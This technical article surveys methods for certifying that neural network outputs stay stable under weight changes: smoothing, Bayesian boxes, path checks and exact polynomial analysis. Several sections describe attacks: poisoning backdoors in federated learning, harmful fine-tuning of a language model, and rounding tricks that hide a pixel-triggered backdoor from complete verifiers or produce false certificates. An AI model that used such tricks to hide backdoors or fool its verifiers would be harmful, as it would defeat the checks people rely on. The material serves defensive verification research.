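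After each round the server scales the averaged weights down, if necessary, so that their norm is at most ρ, and adds Gaussian noise. At the end it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and predicts by majority vote. The certified radius is a limit on the size of the pattern in the training data, and the proof gets from there to the vote through the weights:

1. The learning rate, the share of poisoned examples and similar quantities limit how far the attack can move the weights in the round when it happens.
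2. Each later round of clean training, with its clipping and noise, makes the attacked model harder to tell apart from the model that training would have produced without the attack. The proof measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its limit on the divergence shrinks by a factor of 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1 per round.
3. The vote returns the same label for both models if the divergence between their noisy versions is below −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²), where p_A and p_B are limits on the top two classes' shares of the vote.

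The clean rounds help only if the noise is large compared with ρ. With ρ = σ, ten clean rounds cut the limit on the divergence to about 2% of its original value and raise the certified pattern size nearly sevenfold. With ρ = 5σ, each round multiplies the limit by 0.9999994, so the clean rounds have almost no effect.

Step 3 by itself certifies a label against weight changes. For two models whose weights are a distance d apart, the divergence between the noisy versions is d²/(2σ²). With p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.1, the winning label therefore cannot change for d up to 0.79σ, slightly less than the 0.90σ from the standard smoothing formula. Xie and colleagues used σ = 0.01 for the final copies, a permitted error of 0.001 and a fairly loose confidence limit, so even a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies certifies a distance of only about 0.012.

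The proof also assumes that the attackers act in a single round and that the training loss is convex, which excludes deep networks. Xie and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression, which has one layer, on handwritten characters and loan records. Adding more noise during training allowed them to certify larger patterns but lowered accuracy. The certified patterns were smaller when there were more attackers, and much larger with an averaging rule that gives little weight to outlying clients.

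### Billions of weights

Chen and colleagues applied weight smoothing to language models to limit the damage from any fine-tuning, including harmful fine-tuning. Their result covers a benchmark score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely. If the average score over noisy copies is p before fine-tuning, it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) after fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d.

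For Qwen2.5-7B they found an average safety score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The guarantee then keeps the average above one half only for d below 0.0038. The distances in their own measurements were far larger:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful requests, very low learning rate | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| The same, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
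| The developers' long-context version | 152 |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region. Their appendix gives σ as 0.03 instead of 0.003, but even the larger value would raise the radius only to 0.038, about half the shortest distance in the table.

The noise moves the model much further than any of these changes. With seven billion weights and σ = 0.003, a typical noise vector has length 251. But its component along any one direction is only about σ, and a certificate has to cover the most harmful direction. So robustness to random noise can protect a model against deliberate changes of at most a few σ. Collecting more samples barely raises that limit, as the step from 3.8σ to 5σ showed. A larger σ would raise it if the model could tolerate the added noise.

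Training can increase that tolerance. Chen and colleagues trained a small, 127-million-parameter language model while adding noise with σ = 0.01 to its weights. When they fine-tuned it on instructions, its loss on general text rose from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with a rise from 2.94 to 3.49 for a model trained in the usual way. The reduction in forgetting is useful, but it is an experimental result, not a certificate.

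### Adding up boxes in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, instead of a single setting of them. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compute a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior behaves safely. This bound involves no sampling error.

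1. Draw a weight setting from the posterior and put a box around it, whose width for each weight is proportional to that weight's standard deviation.
2. Pass intervals for both the inputs and the weights through the network. Keep the box if every network in it gives the right label to every input in the stated region.
3. Repeat, then add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes kept, correcting for any overlap.

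If the posterior is Gaussian and the weights are independent, the probability of a box is a product of one simple factor per weight. The random draws only determine where the boxes are placed. An unlucky draw makes the total probability smaller, but the total is still a valid lower limit, so the result needs no confidence level. Adding up the probabilities of boxes in which every network is unsafe gives an upper limit in the same way. A second calculation bounds the network's average prediction, using the worst output in each box and the worst possible output for the probability outside the boxes.

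The number of parameters is again the obstacle. A network for MNIST digits with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 79,510 weights and biases. A box that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean contains each parameter with probability 99.73%, but contains all of them at once with probability below 10⁻⁹³. A single box must extend about 4.4 standard deviations for every parameter to hold half of the posterior probability, and the interval bounds must still certify the label throughout that box.

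This works for small networks with suitable training. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network with one hidden layer of 125 neurons, a single box proved a probability of about 0.8. On MNIST, ordinary training gave low bounds even when each pixel could change by at most 0.001, while training that also rewarded robustness gave useful bounds at 0.1. The bounds got worse as Wicker and colleagues added layers, but a four-layer convolutional network still had useful guarantees on 128-by-128-pixel chest X-rays.

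Sampling would avoid the problem of size, because the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of weights. Wicker and colleagues mention earlier methods that estimate the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe, to within a chosen error at a stated confidence. By a standard bound, checking about 1,060 such networks is enough to estimate this probability to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. But checking individual networks proves nothing about their neighbors. A safe box guarantees that every network on a path inside it is safe, though a path between two safe boxes may leave both.

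### Explanations that outlast a model

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered a decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that they would have gotten the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. If the bank then retrains its model, the applicant may earn the extra money and still be rejected.

Limiting how far the weights can move doesn't suit this problem, because retraining can change the weights a lot while hardly changing the predictions. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) therefore allows any change in the weights, provided that predictions on realistic data change only a little. It models the changes in prediction as random and defines a Stability score for each proposed explanation. If the score is high enough, the explanation remains valid for the new model with high probability.

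The proof needs the model's Lipschitz constant near the input. This constant is often unavailable, so in practice the method uses approximations, which lose the strict guarantee. The result also depends on the assumption that real retraining behaves like the random changes in the proof. An interval certificate would not need this assumption and would cover every model in a box of weights, but the box would have to be wide enough to contain the retrained model.

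### Probability over changes and confidence over samples

In these results, "probability" can mean either the share of weight changes that are safe or the chance that an unlucky sample has led to a false claim.

| Method | What stays the same | For which changes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points on a path | the network's own label | all but a small share of the path | stated, such as 99% |
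| Weight smoothing | the label from the noisy vote | every change within the radius | stated, such as 99.9% |
| Bayesian boxes | the network's own label | a proven share of the posterior | no sampling error |
| Stability score | the explanation's validity | most changes under an assumed distribution | none beyond that probability |
| Interval certificate for a box | the network's own label | every change in the box | no sampling error |

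The difference matters most when someone chooses the weight change. An attacker who knows the network can choose a change from the 0.46% of a path that the sampling guarantee doesn't cover, or from the unsafe part of a posterior. But they can't make an unlucky sample more likely without tampering with the random numbers.

If someone repeats a failed test at α = 0.01 with fresh samples until it passes, a false claim has up to a 63% chance of being certified within 100 tries. The stated confidence also applies to only one input at a time. Certifying 10,000 images at 99.9% confidence each could produce ten false certificates on average. If all the images share one set of noisy networks, as in CRFL, a single unlucky draw can make many of the certificates false at once.

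## Proving the stretch between sampled points

Random samples can limit the share of a path on which a label differs, but they can't rule out a brief flip. Samples combined with a valid bound on how fast the margin changes can. Suppose the starting class's margin m(t) changes by at most L per unit of t anywhere on the path. Divide the path into cells of width h and evaluate the network at the center of each. No point in a cell is further than h/2 from the center, so the margin throughout the cell is at least

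m(center) − L·h/2

If this number is positive in every cell, the label is fixed on the whole path. This check uses the same evaluations as an ordinary grid check but requires each sampled margin to exceed L·h/2 instead of zero.

For the two-neuron network with x = 1 and b = 1.9, the score on the straight path from A to B is 8t² − 8t + 2.1. It falls from 2.1 to 0.1 at the midpoint and rises again, so the label never changes. The path-metric bound is 8t from the start of the path and 8|t − s| between any two points t and s on it, so L = 8. With 40 cells, h is 0.025 and every center must score above 0.1. The lowest center scores 0.10125, so all 40 cells pass, and 40 is the smallest number of equal cells that works. The looser layer-by-layer bound gives L ≈ 11.3, which raises that minimum to 57.

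The stricter test also shows when a grid is too coarse. The 20-point grid that missed a flip at b = 2.001 had points 1/19 apart. With L = 8, a proof would need every score on that grid to be above 0.21, but the lowest was 0.0045.

### Longer steps where the margin is large

Cells of equal width waste evaluations where the margin is large. At t = 0 the margin is 2.1, which guarantees the label up to t = 2.1/8, or about 0.26, ten times the width of a cell. We can instead move from t to t + m(t)/L at each step. The margin can't reach zero before the next point, and evaluating the network there shows whether it is still positive.

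In the example, this rule moves t to t² + 0.2625, so the first points are 0, 0.2625, 0.331 and 0.372. The steps shrink to 0.0125 near the midpoint and then lengthen. The 24th evaluation, at t ≈ 0.904, covers the rest of the path.

Walking uses each evaluation in only one direction, although the bound holds in both. Around every evaluated point y, the margin lies above the inverted V given by m(y) − L·|t − y|. Together these shapes form a sawtooth that lies below the true curve. Between neighboring points y₁ and y₂, the lowest point of the sawtooth has height

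½·[m(y₁) + m(y₂)] − ½·L·(y₂ − y₁)

If we start with the two ends of the path and always evaluate next at the lowest point of the sawtooth, the whole sawtooth is above zero after 17 evaluations.

Adapting the bound to each cell reduces the number of cells further. The score's true slope is 16t − 8, which is steepest at the ends and zero at the midpoint. If we use the steepest slope within each cell and halve every cell that fails, six cells cover the path.

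| Method | Slope bound | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cells | 8 everywhere | 40 |
| Steps of margin/L | 8 everywhere | 24 |
| Sawtooth | 8 everywhere | 17 |
| Halving failed cells | steepest slope in each cell | 11 |

The last row is a best case, because norm and path-metric bounds miss the cancellation that flattens the score near the midpoint.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, used the sawtooth search to find the lowest and highest outputs a network can produce when some of its inputs vary. When several inputs vary, their tool DeepGO nests the searches, so that for each trial value of the first input it searches over the second, and so on. DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average across six small networks with two inputs. On the hardest, which had six layers, it took 15 seconds, while SHERLOCK, a tool based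 on integer programming, took almost 10 minutes and Reluplex ran out of time. The SHERLOCK and Reluplex results came from an earlier paper and were obtained on a more powerful computer.

The search gets harder as more inputs vary, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) names as the method's main restriction. Ruan and colleagues varied eight pixels in small images of digits. For one image of a zero, they report that the network's confidence in "zero" stayed between 74.36% and 99.98% whatever values those pixels took. A path through weight space has only one variable, t, so it is the easiest case for this search.

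Ruan and colleagues propose a shortcut that would undermine a proof. To save evaluations, they replace L with the steepest slope between neighboring evaluated points, multiplied by a factor above 1. They argue that the search still converges because this estimate eventually exceeds the true maximum slope. But a real search stops after finitely many evaluations, when the estimate may still be too low. On the path from A to B with b = 3, both ends score 1, so the first slope estimate is zero. A search that used this rule from the start would stop there and report a minimum of 1, while the true minimum is −1.

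### What the proof costs

The number of equal cells needed is roughly L divided by twice the smallest margin on the path. Raising b from 1.9 to 1.99 cuts the smallest margin from 0.1 to 0.01 and raises the number of cells from 40 to 400. At b = 1.99, stepping by margin/L takes fewer evaluations, about 85, because only the steps near the bottom of the dip have to be short. At b = 1.999, the two methods take 4,000 cells and about 280 steps.

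At b = 2 the score touches zero at the midpoint without becoming negative, and neither method can finish. The stepping rule replaces t with t² + ¼, which brings t ever closer to ½ without reaching it. With equal cells, those nearest the midpoint fail however narrow they are. If b is slightly above 2, so that the label does flip, the steps shrink as they approach the flip and never pass it. A program therefore needs a smallest allowed step, at which it stops and returns "unknown".

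Apart from such ties, enough evaluations with a valid L settle every case. If the margin is positive on the whole path, including both ends, it has a positive minimum, and sufficiently narrow cells will prove the label. If it is negative somewhere, a sufficiently fine grid will land on a negative point. (This assumes exact arithmetic, since rounding errors in the check can affect the result.)

Splitting the path can make a very loose bound useful. For ten layers of width 100, the norm bound has a factor of about 5.2×10⁸. If the weights move by up to 0.0004 along a straight path, as they might in 8-bit rounding, L is about 210,000. If the margin also stays near 10, about 10,000 evaluations prove that the label stays fixed along the whole path. Each evaluation takes about 100,000 multiplications, so the proof needs about a billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. Splitting would not help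 with a bound as large as the 10²⁶⁴ that Newhouse and colleagues computed for their transformer.

The number of cells in a grid over a whole box of weights grows exponentially with the number of weights. At 40 cells per weight, the four weights of the two-neuron network give 2.56 million cells, and 100 weights give about 10¹⁶⁰. A path stays one-dimensional however many weights change along it, though extra weights make each evaluation slower and may increase L. A flat triangle of mixtures of three networks has two dimensions, so it would need on the order of 40² cells.

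The network at each t needs to be constructed only once for a whole test set, since it can process every input. With equal cells, the input with the smallest margin relative to its own L determines how many cells are needed. Certifying most inputs on a coarse grid and refining the grid only for those that fail takes less computation. Inputs whose labels actually change will keep failing until a sampled point falls where the label has flipped.

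### Enclosing the weights on each piece

Interval bound propagation can replace L. On a short piece of a straight path, from t = a to t = b′, each weight lies between its values at the two ends. These ranges form a box, and passing intervals through the network gives a lower bound on the margin for the whole box. If the bound is positive, the label is fixed on that piece; otherwise, we cut the piece in half and try again.

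In the example with b = 1.9, the first neuron's weights are at least 2(1 − b′) on the piece and the second's are at least 2a, so the score is at least

4(1 − b′)² + 4a² − 1.9

For the whole path, this bound is −1.9 because the box includes the setting where all four weights are zero. For the first quarter, it is +0.35, so that piece needs no further splitting. Near the midpoint, the pieces have to shrink to 1/64 of the path. Covering the whole path takes 18 pieces and 35 interval passes, including the failed ones.

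This is more passes than the sawtooth needs, and each one takes more computation than an ordinary evaluation. But the method needs no separate calculation of L, and its bounds reflect the weights and activations on each piece. The same 18 boxes also certify the label on any other path that stays inside them, so they still apply if the weights stray slightly from the straight line.

For a single input, the intervals shrink to exact values as the pieces of the path get shorter, so any positive margin can eventually be proved, although a deep network may require very short pieces. Enclosing the inputs in a box as well extends the proof to a region of inputs. Shortening the pieces doesn't narrow this box, so the program may have to split the inputs too.

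Interval arithmetic treats the weights as if they varied independently, but on a straight path every weight is a linear function of t. A program could instead keep t as a variable and bound each neuron's output between two linear functions of t. Weng and colleagues' linear bounds for weight boxes work in a similar way. Because t is the only variable, the final bounds on the margin are two straight lines, whose lowest and highest values are at the ends of the piece.

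### Finding every flip exactly

For a ReLU network with a fixed input, we can calculate exactly where the label changes as the weights move along a straight path. Let t be the position along that path. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights that are linear in t. Each weight layer therefore raises the degree by at most one, so the logits are polynomials in t of degree at most the number of weight layers. Biases don't raise this limit, because only the weights of later layers multiply them.

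The polynomial structure is well known. *Reconstruction of training samples from loss functions* (Sannai, 2018) used it to show that complete knowledge of a network's loss function reveals its training inputs up to a scale factor. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2018) proved a version that includes biases and used it to study local minima of the loss.

To apply it to a path, we work through the network one layer at a time:

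1. The weighted sums in the first layer are linear in t, so each one crosses zero at most once. These crossings divide the path into stretches.
2. Within each stretch, the second layer's weighted sums are polynomials of degree at most two, so each can cross zero up to twice. These crossings divide the stretch further. The same procedure continues through the hidden layers, with the degree rising by at most one each time.
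3. In every final stretch, subtract each rival logit from the predicted class's logit. If each difference is positive at one point and has no root in the stretch, including its ends, the label is fixed there.

Sturm's theorem counts the distinct real roots of a polynomial in an interval by a finite calculation, without a grid. The exact method can therefore handle even a tie, which grids and interval bounds cannot.

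In the example, both neurons are on for every t strictly between 0 and 1, so the path is a single stretch on which the score is 8t² − 8t + 4 − b. Completing the square gives a minimum of 2 − b at t = ½, which proves that x = 1 keeps its label for every b below 2.

The number of stretches can grow quickly in larger networks. With n neurons per layer, hidden layer k can cut each existing stretch into as many as kn + 1 pieces. Three hidden layers of 100 neurons can therefore produce up to 101 × 201 × 301, or about 6.1 million, stretches, and nine such layers can produce up to about 4×10²³. A short path on which few ReLUs switch would have far fewer.

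Results on the corresponding problem for inputs are encouraging. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) fixes the weights, moves the input along a straight line, and uses an algorithm called ExactLine to find each point where the line bends as it passes through the network. Linear layers keep the line straight, and a ReLU bends it only where a coordinate crosses zero. The outputs are linear between bends, so every label change is easy to find. The worst-case number of pieces again grows exponentially with depth, but most ReLUs don't switch along a typical line. ExactLine often finished in seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

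Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, varying the distance of another aircraft approaching head-on. They found a stretch of distances where the network advised a strong left turn, inside a range where it otherwise advised a weak one. A plot made from sampled distances did not show that stretch.

ExactLine also works without modification for some weight paths, such as those that change only one hidden layer. For a fixed input, the activations entering that layer stay the same, so its weighted sums move along a straight line as t increases. All later layers have fixed weights, so the algorithm can follow this line through them as it would a line of inputs.

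If only the final layer changes, the gap between any two logits is linear in t, so its lowest value is at one end of the path. An input with the same label at both ends, and no tie at either, therefore has that label everywhere in between. Fine-tuning only the last layer is common, and in that case testing the two endpoint networks is enough to prove that an input's label stays fixed on the straight path between them.

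The same fact lets an engineer correct the labels of a few inputs and guarantee that other chosen inputs keep theirs. Each required label is a set of linear inequalities in the final layer's weights. Linear programming can find the smallest change, measured by the largest move of any one weight, that satisfies them all with a chosen margin, or show that none exists. Every input whose label the engineer chose to preserve then keeps it along the whole straight path to the repaired network. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs left out of the linear program.

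The exact method doesn't cover transformers when several layers change, because softmax and the usual normalization steps aren't polynomials. The grid argument still works with a valid L, and interval subdivision still works if the program can enclose the range of each operation.

### Rotated images

Methods that combine samples with a slope bound are already well developed for image rotations. As the angle changes, the rotated image follows a curved path through the space of inputs. Each pixel's value is a complicated function of the angle, because the rotated pixel grid doesn't line up with the original one and software has to interpolate.

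In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, which encloses each pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle. They illustrate it with one pixel of a handwritten digit, for angles from 0 to π/4 radians:

1. Sample some angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
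2. Fit the highest line, on average, that stays below the sampled values. Here it is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle. The true curve may still dip below this line between samples.
3. Use a slope bound to limit how far it can dip. As in the grid argument, the program combines the value at the center of each cell with the slope bound times half the width, and it keeps splitting the worst cell. With a tolerance of 0.02, it found a dip of 0.08.
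4. Lower the line by the dip plus the tolerance, to 0.97 − 0.90φ. The line now lies below the pixel's value at every angle in the range.

A similar line above the curve completes the enclosure. A neural network verifier then checks that every image within the enclosures gets the right label. Among MNIST images that the network classified correctly, DeepG certified 87.8% for all rotations up to 30 degrees in either direction. Using intervals instead of sloping lines certified 7.1%. For shifts of up to two pixels both horizontally and vertically, DeepG certified 77% and intervals certified 0%.

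Finer splitting closes most of the remaining gap. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) rebuilt DeepG to run on graphics processors. They divided the range of rotations into sub-ranges and verified each separately, using 100 images from each dataset.

| Images and rotations | Sub-range | Certified | DeepG, seconds per image | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
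| MNIST, ±30° | 6° | 86% | 48.38 | 1.14 |
| MNIST, ±30° | 1° | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 1° | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |

The 98% in the second row includes every image that the network classified correctly without rotation. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, and the rest comes from the algorithm. DeepG repeatedly splits its worst cell, and each split depends on the result of the previous one. Cohen and colleagues use many equal cells and compute them all at once, which takes more evaluations but much less time. The same trade-off exists on a weight path. Stepping is sequential, while equal cells can be computed in parallel, but each cell needs its own copy of the weights.

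The new version also certified 18% of Tiny-ImageNet images for rotations up to 5 degrees, at 3.73 seconds per image. The network for this test had no special training for rotations.

For larger networks, *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies the sampling idea to the majority vote used in randomized smoothing. It rotates an image to many sampled angles and checks that the vote gives the same label at each. Each sampled rotation has a certified radius, and the vote gives the same label for every image within that distance. If every rotation in the range is closer to some sampled rotation than the smallest certified radius, the vote is the same at every angle in the range.

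The distance from any rotated image to the nearest sample can be bounded with a second, finer grid and a Lipschitz bound on the distance itself. This step uses only the images, so it doesn't require running the classifier. With 556 sampled angles and 200 finer points per gap, the distance calculation took less than two seconds on average per CIFAR-10 image. Running the classifier at every finer point would have meant certifying about 111,000 rotated images instead of 556, each with up to 10,000 noisy copies.

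Li and colleagues certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 30.4% of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, at 99.9% confidence. The smoothed ImageNet classifier was 46.2% accurate on unrotated images. Certification usually took 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image.

*General Lipschitz*, by Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, proves a theorem about smooth curves of transformation settings, such as brightness and contrast changing together. The theorem bounds how fast the smoothed classifier's probability for the correct class can change at each point and adds up these bounds along the curve, much like integrating a local Lipschitz constant along a weight path. On ImageNet, the paper reports 49% certified accuracy for shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, compared with 28% for TSS. However, the theorem needs true upper bounds, while the paper's software estimates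 them from random samples and interpolates between grid points, so these figures are weaker evidence than the theorem alone would suggest.

### Chaining smoothing certificates along a weight path

The approach of Li and colleagues is simpler for a straight path through weight space, because we know the distance between any two points exactly. If the vote over noisy copies of a network has a certified radius R, its winning label stays the same within a distance R in both directions along the path. Certifying a path of length D therefore takes slightly more than D/(2R) sampled networks, provided that each has the same winning label and a radius of at least R.

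Proving the stretches between sampled points could extend guarantees that are too short to cover ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues guaranteed that Qwen2.5-7B's average safety score stays above one half, but only up to a distance of 0.0038, while fine-tuning on general instructions at a low learning rate moved the weights by 0.25. If the average over noisy copies stayed at 0.9 or higher at each sampled point, about 33 points would cover that path, and about 20,000 would cover the path to the developers' long-context version, at a distance of 152.

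These points lie on the line to a known endpoint, so the chain can't protect a model against fine-tuning that hasn't happened yet. If the average falls along the line, the radius shrinks and the path needs more points. Once the average reaches one half, the chain stops. Each point also requires its own large sample of noisy copies. For 99% confidence in the whole chain of 33 points, the permitted probability of error at each point must be about 0.0003.

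## Rounding errors and machine-checked certificates

The proofs so far treat weights, inputs and logits as real numbers. Computers usually store them in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Each addition or multiplication rounds its result to a number the format can hold. The rounding error is at most about 0.00000006 for results between 1 and 2, but it can be as large as 4 for results near 100 million.

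Suppose a network's score is 1, but the program adds 100,000,000 to it and later subtracts the same amount. In real arithmetic the score is still 1. In float32, 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000, so the computed score is 0 and no longer determines the label.

A rounded computation has neither the Lipschitz bound nor the continuity that the certificates rely on. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still round to different numbers. If a program rounds to the nearest integer, 0.4999 becomes 0 and 0.5001 becomes 1, and moving both inputs closer to 0.5 doesn't shrink the jump. Because of such jumps, a margin can go from positive to negative without equaling zero. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) therefore treats a network in real arithmetic, in float32 and in fixed-point integers as three different functions.

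The certifier also rounds when it computes norms, margins and radii, so its own answer can be wrong even if the network runs exactly.

### False proofs from complete verifiers

Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because they certify inputs right up to the point where a label would change. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, which encodes verification as a mixed-integer linear program. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify only just certified it, then found the image within the allowed perturbation that came closest to getting another label. They then made tiny random changes to that image, each moving a pixel by at most 0.0000002, and kept those that lowered the margin.

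They tried this on 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five standard ways of computing the same convolutions. Rounding flipped a certified label in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less precise, accounted for 32 of the 82.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified none of the dimmed MNIST images because its bounds were too loose for inputs so close to the limit. But loose bounds don't always prevent false certificates, and Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN also gave one. For the same reason, they reject the fix of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999.

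In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021), the attacker designs the whole network. One neuron computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is larger than 2⁵³, beyond which 64-bit floating point cannot represent every whole number. The deployed network adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1. The solver inside MIPVerify adds in a different order, so rounding removes the 1 and the result is 0. MIPVerify then wrongly concludes that one of the two labels never occurs. The error occurred with all three solvers tested, at every setting.

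Such huge weights are easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues replaced each with a product of ordinary-looking weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. Even at the smallest ω they tried, all three solvers gave wrong answers on more than 92% of these networks. They used the trick to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier, triggered by a bright pixel in the top left corner. Very small random changes to the weights defeat this particular attack. If ω is 10¹⁷, changing one of its two copies by one part in ten billion leaves a difference of ten million, which is too large to be lost in rounding.

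### A certifier with verified code

Ordinary programming mistakes can be as damaging as rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the software released with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*:

- When computing a layer's norm, the software added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length to avoid dividing by zero. In layers with small weights this made the norm, and so the Lipschitz constant, too small.
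- When all the logits were equal, the software certified the input at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary.
- With weights near 10⁻³⁸, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the software certified everything.

To exploit the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary MNIST network while doubling those in the next. Because of the rescaling symmetry, the network's function stayed essentially the same. The software then reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly labeled and robust at radius 1.58, but they found changes within that radius that flipped the labels of 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

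Even with these flaws fixed, the method would have a problem, because power iteration approaches a matrix's norm from below. For example, if a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and a perpendicular direction by 4, its norm is 4. Power iteration started halfway between the two directions estimates 3.54, then 3.78. A certificate needs an upper bound, so Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration instead. Gram iteration replaces the matrix M by MᵀM n times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes n further square roots. The result is never below the true norm. For the same matrix, it is 5, 4.28 and 4.05 for n = 0, 1 and 2.

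The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language in which a computer checks that the code meets its specification, and it uses exact fractions throughout. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, the certifier certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified software. But computing the norms was slow, taking 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

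*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents a method for automatically checking whether a certifier's design is sound for every possible network. This is harder than checking it for one known architecture, because the certifier can take different steps on different architectures.

### Counterexamples to the verified certifier

The Dafny specification describes a network that computes in real arithmetic, so it doesn't account for rounding, as Tobler and colleagues acknowledge. Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, so they might still hold when the network rounds. Murray tested this on Tobler and colleagues' three networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

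Murray first searched for any counterexample. The search started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary, and then narrowed in on pairs of nearby inputs that the float32 network labeled differently, where one input in each pair was certified. Murray stopped after finding 30 pairs for each network. Their radii ranged from about 4×10⁻⁸ to 2×10⁻⁶, which is far too small to matter in practice but enough to show that the certificates are unsound. With 16-bit floating point, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

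A second search used the radii at which people would certify these networks in practice (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141) and only real images with 8-bit pixel values. It found no false certificates. The rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the test with room to spare, but the certifier never checks how large the errors are.

An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors large with the add-and-subtract trick. Murray added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and changed the output biases to cancel it. Near a million, neighboring float32 numbers are 1/16 apart, and the network's rounding error grew by about six orders of magnitude. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier's results also hardly changed, because biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant.

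The verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the float32 network labeled differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 refuted certificates for Fashion MNIST (2.5% of those issued) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

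### Adding rounding to the certificate

No larger Lipschitz constant can fix this, since the rounded network has none. Murray keeps the constant for real arithmetic and separately bounds how far rounding can move the margin. For each rival class, the certificate requires

computed margin at x > L·ε + E_center + E_ball

where L is the Lipschitz constant of that margin. The proof crosses from floating point to real arithmetic and back. The real margin at x is at least the computed one minus E_center. At any other input within ε, the real margin is lower by at most L·ε, and the margin the program would compute there is lower again by at most E_ball. That last term has to hold for every input in the ball, including those the program never runs.

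The rounding bounds come from working through the network one layer at a time. If rounding has moved the activations entering layer l by at most D_{l−1}, it has moved those leaving the layer by at most

D_l = α_l·D_{l−1} + β_l

In float32, α_l is barely larger than the layer's norm, since the layer can stretch earlier errors just as it stretches anything else. β_l covers the layer's new rounding errors, and its main term is about

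(n + 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · ‖|W_l|‖ · r

Here n is the number of inputs to each neuron, r is an upper bound on the length of the activation vector entering the layer, and |W_l| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are necessary because the rounding errors of large terms remain even when the terms cancel. The certifier also checks at each layer that no number can exceed the largest value the format can hold.

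If the network is available before deployment, a float64 run can tighten these bounds. The measured difference between the float32 and float64 activations at x replaces most of the worst-case estimate at that point, and the measured activation sizes give a smaller r for the whole ball. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

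| Dataset | Real arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with float64 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the length of its inputs relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the L·ε term grows with the radius. The CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one point.

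Murray's certifier rejected every known counterexample and certified nothing on the three altered networks at the usual radii. It also certified nothing in 16-bit floating point. Running Gram iteration in float64, with a proven bound on its rounding error, cut the time for the norm calculation for CIFAR-10 from many hours to 19.5 seconds.

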